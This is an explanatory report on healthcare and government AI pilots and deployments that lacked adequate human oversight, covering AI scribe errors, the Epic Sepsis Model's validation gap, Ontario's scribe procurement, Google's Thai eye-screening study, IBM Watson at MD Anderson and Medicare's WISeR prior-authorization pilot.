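# Failed healthcare and industrial AI pilots that lacked human oversight: patterns and causes

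## What is an AI pilot, and what does human oversight of one consist of?

An AI pilot is an organisation's first, limited use of an artificial intelligence system in real work, made to find out whether to continue or extend that use. Hospitals have piloted software that drafts clinical notes and software that warns when patients are getting worse. Industrial companies have piloted vehicles that steer themselves. Any such system will sometimes be wrong, and human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people notice errors, correct them and, if they keep occurring, switch the system off. Some organisations have started projects with only some of these arrangements, or none, and some of those projects have failed. Whether the missing oversight caused the failures is hard to establish, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a pilot, as oversight and as failure.

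### Pilots, rollouts and deployments

The UK Cabinet Office acknowledges in *Testing and piloting services* (2021) that "piloting" has come to mean many different things across government.

In a laboratory evaluation, nobody's work depends on the output. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI scribes, which are software products that listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the scribes and searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. The products were already on the market, but this was a laboratory evaluation because no real patient appeared in the study and no doctor relied on the notes.

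A first rollout can look like a pilot from outside, with a few sites, a few users and a start date, but the organisation has already decided to go ahead. *What is the difference between a trial and a pilot*, a guide from the Association for Project Management, defines a pilot as a test of an idea before anyone commits substantial resources. A "trial", by contrast, belongs to a committed project and only manages the risk of rolling it out. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of British government pilots, makes the same distinction, saying that a pilot is redundant and should not be run if the policy is already "cast in stone". A useful test is whether a bad result could have stopped the project.

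In a full deployment, the organisation relies on the system in its normal operations. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, treats a use as operational once an agency actively authorises it or uses it to support its functions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines pilots circularly, as uses in "a limited test or pilot capacity".

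Calling an AI system a pilot can reduce the oversight it must have. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB set minimum safety practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that normally includes patient diagnosis and treatment. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency still applies the minimum practices "where practicable". Under the reporting guidance, agencies answer questions about testing, monitoring and fail-safes only for high-impact uses in full deployment. There is a case for this leniency, since rules that require as much work for twenty users as for twenty thousand would discourage small experiments, but it applies when staff know least about how a system goes wrong.

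### The five oversight functions

Human oversight of an AI pilot consists of five arrangements. A local test checks the system on the organisation's own cases, against known correct answers, before anyone relies on it. A reviewer is a named person who checks outputs and has the time, information and authority to overrule them. An error channel lets staff report suspected AI errors to someone who must act on them. Monitoring regularly measures the system's performance after launch. A stop rule sets out in advance the conditions for switching the system off, and comes with a working fallback.

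The practices in OMB's memorandum are nearly the same: testing before deployment, human oversight, user feedback, ongoing monitoring and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The main gap is in the stop rule, which requires agencies to discontinue a use that does not comply with these practices, but a system can comply with all of them and still perform badly.

An invented example shows how the five fit together. A family practice tries out an AI scribe. A doctor tells a patient with painful, inflamed shoulders to take 15 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, each morning, but the scribe records 50 mg in the draft note. Doctors prescribe 50 mg for other conditions, so the dose doesn't look unusual. The doctor's own prescription is correct, but a colleague who renews the drug from the note a month later could prescribe the wrong dose.

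AI scribes do make errors of this type. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. Nineteen of those drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physicians rated as a serious or imminent risk to the patient if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded 145 mg as 160 mg.

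A local test's chance of catching the prednisolone error depends on how often the scribe makes it. If the scribe confuses fifteen and fifty in one note out of 200, a test on 20 recorded consultations has about a one-in-ten chance of showing the error even once, and the practice would need about 600 recordings to have a 95% chance. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found no errors in numbers, although all six made other errors. Unless a test is large, a result like that is weak evidence that the error is absent. A small test can still reveal frequent faults. Ontario's procurement agency gave bidders the same two simulated recordings, and 12 of the 20 scribes it later approved wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial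 Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

The practice also has to decide what counts as an error before it starts counting. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of their notes, with failures concentrated in allergy and medication information. They used AI models to propose and vet the errors, and two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33. But when the team gave the same reviewing model the same evidence with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that survived review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A tripled dose should count as an error under any sensible standard, but much of what a tester finds in a clinical note is less clear-cut.

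The doctor who signs the note is its reviewer. Some errors are easy for her to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe, used by cardiologists working in Dutch, that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". A dose of fifty written for fifteen is harder to notice. The doctor will catch it if she reads that line while she still remembers the conversation, but not if she signs without reading. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. At Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts unedited. Some of those drafts presumably needed no changes, so the figure is only an upper limit on unread notes in that group. A missing dose is harder to catch than a wrong one, because the doctor has to notice the gap and fill it from memory. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient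 AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason to weight omissions heavily. Omissions were also the most common error at Davis, found in 18% of the notes that physicians checked.

Suppose she does catch the error, changes fifty to fifteen, signs the note, and sees the next patient. Without a channel for reporting errors, neither her colleagues nor the vendor will learn of it. With one, a handful of reports about "-teen" and "-ty" numbers could expose a pattern that no single doctor would see. But the reports can't show how common the error is, because most people never send any. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the feedback button in a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. Over 50,123 visits, 415 of 470 physicians sent no written comment. Comments arrived for 0.93% of visits, and a single user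 wrote 151 of the 467. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments, enough to show that the problem existed, but the researchers point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. When the Davis project asked its physicians directly about particular notes, they found some fault in about a third of them. The comparison is rough, because the two hospitals may have used different products and the physicians were answering different questions. Still, the software alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and a third.

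Monitoring can catch problems even when nobody complains. Each month the practice could compare a sample of notes with their recordings, which would give it some chance of noticing that a software update had made number errors more frequent. Other measures take less work but are less precise. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking how much of each draft physicians change (the median was 9.0% of the words), with attention to notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all. Correcting "fifty" to "fifteen" changes one word, so fixing the prednisolone error would barely affect this measure. A falling edit rate could mean either better drafts or less careful doctors. The median also came from the vendor, which could supply edit data for only 960 of the 7,545 notes because of technical problems.

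The stop rule relies on the other functions to find errors and turns their findings into a decision, so it is only as good as they are. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the practice writes 1,000 notes a month and five contain the wrong dose. Doctors correct four and miss one, and they report one in ten of those they correct. A rule to switch off after two reports in a month would be triggered in about one month out of sixteen, while roughly one wrong dose a month would enter the records. A monthly check of 200 notes against the recordings would find at least one dose error in nearly two months out of three, and the stop rule could be based on those findings. Even after a prompt stop, someone has to go back through the earlier notes, because stopping doesn't correct them.

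Tian (2026) doubts that an organisation can have all this ready at the start. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, which draws on an 18-month project at a hospital in Hebei, China, argues that the capacity to govern clinical AI develops during implementation, as practical conflicts force people to settle who is responsible for what. The hospital suspended one of its AI tools, for example, until it was clear who had authority over updates. The argument is plausible, and the case comes from staff documenting their own institution. But Tian's framework also calls for authorisation and accountability to be in place before clinical use begins, so the disagreement is mostly about how complete the arrangements must be on the first day.

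### Oversight on paper

An organisation can lack an oversight function altogether, or it can have one that exists only in documents. Ontario's scribe programme is an example, though it was not a pilot, because health-care providers have been able to buy the approved products since April 2025. The procurement agency did test the scribes, as described above, but accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points, against 159 for a business presence in the province, and there was no pass mark. The Auditor General of Ontario noted that a bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to check each note, but they did not have to confirm that they had. The same audit found that the province's process for its own AI projects included a tracking step after approval, but the responsible ministry had not set roles, guidelines or timelines for it.

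Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported criticism of the audit, and doctors told JMIR, the Journal of Medical Internet Research, that AI scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the note. They may well be right, but accuracy then depends entirely on that review, which Ontario recommended without verifying that it took place. Requiring a signature would be only a partial fix, because a doctor can sign a note without reading it.

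Endrit Meta argues in *The AI pilot trap* (Health Data Management) that a hospital's AI committee may review a tool yet have no authority over purchasing, clinical operations or changes to the record system. Meta wants hospitals to decide, before wider use, which conditions trigger a pause and who may remove the tool. Researchers who ask only whether a hospital has a review policy will count a committee without such authority as oversight, and when they look for the causes of a later failure, it will appear to have happened despite oversight.

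### Three senses of failure

A pilot can fail if the organisation abandons it, if it causes harm or serious error, or if it runs without incident but does not do its job, as when an AI scribe saves no time. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians reported that editing and proofreading offset the time they had gained. However, *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis in which scribes moderately reduced documentation work, although the studies were generally of low quality and their results varied widely.

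These senses can coincide. *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) describes the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system, which broke down within hours of its launch and left crews unable to reach patients in time. But often a pilot fails in one sense and not in another. If the family practice finds the dose error in its first week and drops the scribe, the product has failed but the pilot has served its purpose, and Jowell would count it a success. If the practice never notices the error and renews the contract while a patient takes more than three times the intended dose, the pilot looks like a success on every measure except patient safety, which matters most. If the error leads the doctors to check every line against memory, and they go home no earlier than before, nobody is harmed but the money spent on the scribe is wasted.

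### Which cases count

Each case below is based on a public record from an auditor, inspector, court or accident investigator, on a peer-reviewed study, or, failing that, on strong reporting. Many of the best-known examples were full deployments rather than pilots, and some of the systems are still running, so each case description includes the system's status and the sense in which it failed.

Cases that meet this rule are not a random sample. Auditors and investigators tend to go where they suspect trouble, and a hospital that catches an error early and quietly fixes it rarely leaves a public record. Failures can also go unrecorded, because an organisation with no way to report errors and no monitoring may have nothing for an investigator to find. Heeks and colleagues complained in 1999 that published accounts of health information systems made success look more common than it was, since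 conference audiences heard about the pilot and seldom about the failure to repeat it elsewhere. The cases can therefore show in detail how errors got past people, but not how often pilots fail, and the failure-rate statistics in circulation have problems too.

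## What happens when a medical AI tool is not properly tested before use?

An untested medical AI tool can run for years without anyone noticing how often it is wrong. It installs normally and its output looks plausible, so the errors stay hidden until somebody compares many outputs with what happened to the patients. The best-documented case is a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before researchers at the University of Michigan published such a comparison.

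### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of milder illness. Epic Systems' medical-records software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a risk score for each hospital patient several times an hour and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hospitals adopted the model as part of their normal operations rather than as a pilot, and many still run the original version.

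Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

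A nurse can't tell from an AUC how far to trust an alarm, because an alarm's reliability depends on the score threshold that triggers it. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the researchers counted a hospital stay as flagged if the score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis.

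| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they had responded only to the first alarm for each.

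The model's flags were better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays, so flagging 6,971 stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, while the model caught 843. But the patients it didn't flag still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, so a doctor had little reason to be reassured when there was no alarm.

Most of the correct flags were also for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 of these 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. By these figures, the hospital would have had to investigate 38 flagged stays for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of a flag.

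When most alarms are false, people stop responding to alarms, including the true ones, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the problem as much to the burden placed on staff as to the model. If Michigan's staff had acknowledged the same share at random, they would have opened about 110 of the 843 correct alerts. Staff presumably choose better than randomly, since they can see the patient. Still, a hospital that lowers the alert threshold to catch more cases may act on fewer of them.

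### Why the developer's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company used billing codes to identify cases, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies apply, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

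The model's inputs made the problem worse. They included medication orders, as Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, explained to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, which sets off an alarm at 12:15. An evaluation that includes every score from the stay would count that alarm as a success, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

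A second Michigan study, published in 2024, measured how much the model had depended on such clues. The University of Michigan reported that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. The commentary on alert fatigue puts the model's accuracy at 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case the last is barely better than guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of cases there, and the median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the correct alarms came no earlier than the sepsis did.

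Singh thought Epic had answered a question that was of little use to a hospital, though he did not accuse the company of miscalculating. A buyer could hardly have known this from the information sheet alone, but would have found out, as Michigan did, by running the model on its own past patients and excluding the scores that came after treatment.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up. In a statement Jercich quoted, the company argued that the researchers' threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would spare doctors and nurses many false alarms. It also pointed to the 183 patients, whom the model might have caught when doctors did not.

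Raising the threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model would then have missed at least the 1,709 cases it had already missed, and probably more. A different threshold would not improve the AUC of 0.63 either, because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. The claim about the 183 patients is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the 38 flagged stays for each of them. Epic had a stronger point when it said that hospitals need to analyse and tune the model before they use it. That is an argument for local testing, yet hundreds of hospitals had bought the model based on a general accuracy figure.

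Epic had better evidence from a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients either to standard sepsis care or to care in which staff also saw the model's warning. Barey told Siwicki that with the warning, patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour faster, had shorter stays and lived longer, and that the hospital ended the trial early and turned the warning on for everyone. Barey works for Epic, but the trial was MetroHealth's own. In ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Yasir Tarabichi, who ran the trial, stressed that, unlike Michigan's study, it had not relied on a retrospective analysis.

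The results are compatible because a model can rank patients poorly across a whole hospital and still speed up treatment in one emergency department, as long as somebody checks the alarms quickly. At MetroHealth, pharmacists checked them alongside physicians, and according to Barey the hospital had validated the model before the trial. The Michigan study showed that the model performed its task badly in that hospital's records, but not that it had harmed anyone there.

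### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients at four American health systems, over 227,091 hospital encounters. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers ignored scores from after the doctors' first response, so it depends much less on clues from doctors' actions.

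All four health systems used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new version. At the University of Michigan, the new version's data begin in November 2024, more than three years after the university's own researchers published poor test results for the original. Michigan may have had good local reasons, but publishing a bad test result is evidently not enough to take a model out of use. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, while 95 were using the new version.

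Better ranking has not made the alarms reliable. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set each hospital's threshold to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. The reason is mostly that sepsis is rare. Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, on the rate of false alarms among patients without the condition, and on prevalence (how common the condition is):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))]

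The new model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, with an AUC of 0.92. About 18 in every 1,000 stays analysed there involved sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 39 (4%) of the 982 stays without sepsis, so even there, roughly four in five flags were false alarms.

The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they arose within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. A national average would not show either problem.

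These hospitals were also evaluating a model that was already in use, which makes a clean test harder. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis included those orders, so the alarm can help create the evidence that it was right. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

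### What a local test looks like

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's past patient encounters, then used it to score adult patients for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores. They then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters.

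A local test needs known correct answers, which are hard to agree on for sepsis. The team applied three established definitions to the same patients and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The same software's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

The mix of patients also mattered. The overall AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, but about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Those patients seldom have sepsis and are comparatively easy to score as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A figure like this is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alarm for its wards, but a vendor's headline number is unlikely to reflect it.

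Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran a silent test at Tufts Medicine, a smaller group in the Boston area, and found that the method of counting could make an even bigger difference. Researchers usually judge such a model once per patient. For patients who developed sepsis, the Tufts team took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of flags were correct. But a nurse receives alarms hour by hour, without knowing when sepsis will begin. When the team checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alarms to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

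The per-patient method makes the model look better than it is because it ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off earlier in the stay. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger an alarm.

The usual remedy for alert fatigue is to silence further alarms for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and found that eight hours of silence greatly reduced the number of alarms. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule in the Tufts study, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, which then suppresses the later, correct one. The study is a preprint from a single hospital network, and Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients. At Mass General Brigham, where the hospitals had trained the model on their own patients,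 the AUC for predictions over the next eight hours was 0.84. The two teams used different methods, so local training may not explain the whole gap. Any hospital planning to silence alarms could first simulate the rule on its own records.

### Ontario's AI scribes

Ontario did test its AI scribes before approving them, and every product it approved had made at least one kind of error. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, reviewed the notes that each product generated from the two simulated visits. Besides the wrong drug names, they found invented content in the notes from nine of the 20 scribes that were later approved, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. The inventions included therapy referrals and blood test orders that nobody had mentioned, and a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen of the 20 left out key details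 of the patient's mental health in at least one visit, and six did so in both.

Because all the vendors received the same recordings, a single drug name that was hard to hear might account for all 12 wrong drugs. The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and sent them in with a signed statement that they had not edited them. They did not have to demonstrate the product live, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If any did, errors could be more frequent in ordinary use than in the test.

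These errors had little effect on the vendors' scores, because accuracy carried so few of the 530 points. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and the average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy. Without those 12, it would still have passed by 22 points. By contrast, a company that scored nothing for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

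Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It replied that the mandatory and technical criteria together already gave these enough weight. But vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they complied, so the accuracy test was the main check of a product's notes against what people had said. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, though it cited only security and privacy as the reason. It also promised to consider live demonstrations and to find out whether AI scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had read the note.

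These errors occurred in a test with invented patients. The auditors examined how Ontario bought the scribes, and they did not report that a faulty note had harmed anyone. The province also relied on doctors to catch errors when they checked the notes. The scribes remain on sale, so the programme has not been abandoned. But the province had evidence of frequent errors before doctors received any approved scribe, and it had set up its scoring so that this evidence could hardly affect the outcome.

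### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

A tool can also pass a serious laboratory test and then struggle in a clinic, where conditions are different. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness, had been over 90% accurate on stored photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The new system was supposed to give a result within minutes.

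The developers had designed the system to reject photographs that were too poor to read safely. Nurses in busy clinics often worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Patients whose images it rejected were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. This could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads while people queued.

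These findings are consistent with the laboratory result, which measured accuracy only on readable photographs. Suppose the system detects 90% of disease in the images it accepts but rejects 21% of the images from patients who have the disease. Then only about 71% of those patients get a correct automatic result. Most of the others get a referral, which is safe but does little to reduce the specialists' workload.

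The Thai project was a field study, and it did well as a pilot because it found these problems while the system was in a small number of clinics. The researchers were there to watch nurses and patients, so they could see difficulties that would never have appeared in a set of stored images.

### Watson at MD Anderson

The collaboration between IBM and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston often appears in lists of medical AI failures, but there is little public information about the quality of its medical advice. They announced the Oncology Expert Advisor in October 2013. It was meant to use IBM's AI system, Watson, to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that clinicians could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials (ITPro, *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, 2017). MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016 (Becker's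 Hospital Review, *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*).

By then MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes the centre, found that it had skirted the system's purchasing rules, The Cancer Letter reported in *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). The centre had not put most of its agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC out to competitive bidding, according to a news article that MacSurfer republished. The auditors also wrote that the project "was not approved through established IT governance", as quoted by the software company DataBahn in *MD Anderson IBM Watson*.

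Those are failures of procurement and internal approval. The project also had an integration problem, because MD Anderson moved to Epic's records system during the project and the Watson tool did not work with it. Without access to current patient records, the tool was of no use in the clinic, however good its advice.

The auditors reviewed procurement procedures and did not try to establish whether the tool's advice was good. They cautioned readers not to treat their report as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. The audit therefore can't show that doctors failed to test the tool properly, or that a better test would have saved it. Comparing the tool's advice with oncologists' own decisions early on, and setting a fixed point at which poor results would end the spending, might have made the project cheaper to abandon. But that is a guess, because nobody has described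 such an experiment. The tool never entered routine care, where bad advice could have reached patients.

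## Why did human sign-off not catch the errors?

Ontario relied on doctors to catch its AI scribes' errors, and many organisations that use AI in decisions about patients rely on a person's signature for the same purpose. But a signature doesn't show that the person had time to read the evidence or would have reached the same decision without the software. In experiments, even experienced clinicians often follow wrong advice when they believe it comes from a computer. It is much harder to find out how often this happens in a working programme. In a Medicare pilot in six American states, doctors have described denials that look like plain mistakes, but nobody has published figures showing how many such mistakes the reviewers catch.

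### How a request moves through WISeR

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. Traditional Medicare has seldom used prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the payer's approval before a treatment to be sure of payment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing it on a larger scale in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), for six years. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company handles the requests in each state.

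CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, and it had some reason for concern. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) cites a warning from the health department's inspector general that Medicare spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

Suppose a doctor in Oklahoma wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. Her staff upload the patient's records to the online portal of Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, and its software compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the records satisfy the rules, the software can approve the request at once. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata, told CBS News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the clinical data support approval, which is different from 88% of all requests.

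A request that the software doesn't approve goes to a person. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", the programme's word for a denial. Virtix Health, which handles Washington, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that the AI can approve requests but cannot deny them. The company has three days to decide, or two if the doctor shows that a delay could seriously endanger the patient. The regional contractor that normally processes Medicare claims then issues a tracking number for the claim, which takes another two or three days in Washington.

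After a denial, the doctor can send more documents as many times as she likes and ask to discuss the case with one of the company's physicians. She can also give the injection anyway, after warning the patient that Medicare may not pay. The regional contractor will then refuse the claim, and she or the patient can appeal. Because a formal appeal requires a refused claim for a treatment already given, a patient who goes without the injection cannot formally appeal.

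The doctor could skip prior authorization, but then the company reviews her claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays. Either way, the regional contractor has to follow the company's decision, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. So the company's own clinician is the only person who must look at the case before a denial takes effect.

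No comparable rule requires a person to check approvals before they take effect, so wasteful treatments that the software wrongly approves can go unnoticed. The lack of such a rule makes sense if the main danger is that patients lose care they need, but the programme's purpose is to stop waste.

### The launch

CMS announced WISeR in late June 2025 and launched it about six months later. Much of what the public knows about those months comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. EFF (2026) published about 1,000 pages of these records in September, and CMS released more in October.

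About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned CMS that it would start with software that lacked some functions and was not fully tested. It blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time to try the whole process with doctors' offices. CMS did not postpone the start. Innovaccer replied that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, because "auto-affirming is the only path available".

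Approving every request as a fallback meant that no patient would lose a treatment because of unfinished software. But the company wasn't reviewing anything during that time, so Ohio could contribute nothing to a test of AI-assisted review. Patients still faced delays. In March, doctors in Ohio complained of long waits, and one reported cases that had gone more than six weeks without a tracking number. Another wrote that three patients in severe pain had cried at the bedside while waiting to hear about spinal operations. In April, Innovaccer was still finishing and testing some features.

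*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months.

| Company | What CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | On 6 February, 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its portal had missed an extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply in the release |
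| Zyter (Arizona) | By late February CMS had learned that it had sent no decision letters | Said it had joined late, and that the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | On 17 March, blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |

The companies missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer in February and threatened to withhold payments. Later in the year it demanded one from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. The law firm Parker Poe points out in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) that CMS's findings against Virtix concerned its operations and not the accuracy of its AI. In its March letter, CMS also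 questioned the denials themselves, but it did not conclude that they were wrong.

These letters are evidence that CMS was supervising the companies. It noticed missed deadlines within weeks and pressed the companies to fix them. But lateness is easy to measure, because a computer records when a request arrives and when an answer goes out. Somebody has to reread the patient's records to find a wrong denial. A backlog may also push reviewers to work faster, but neither EFF nor Hanson reports how long reviewers spend on a case.

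### The denials

In the first three months, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Approvals made up 47% of one Washington contractor's decisions up to 30 March, according to *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against private insurers' practices.

The number of denials does not measure the number of errors, because CMS built WISeR to refuse some treatments and a denial may only mean that a document was missing. Critics compare WISeR with Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. But Medicare Advantage plans require approval for a much wider range of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS already suspected of overuse. Even perfect reviewers would probably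 approve a smaller share of WISeR requests.

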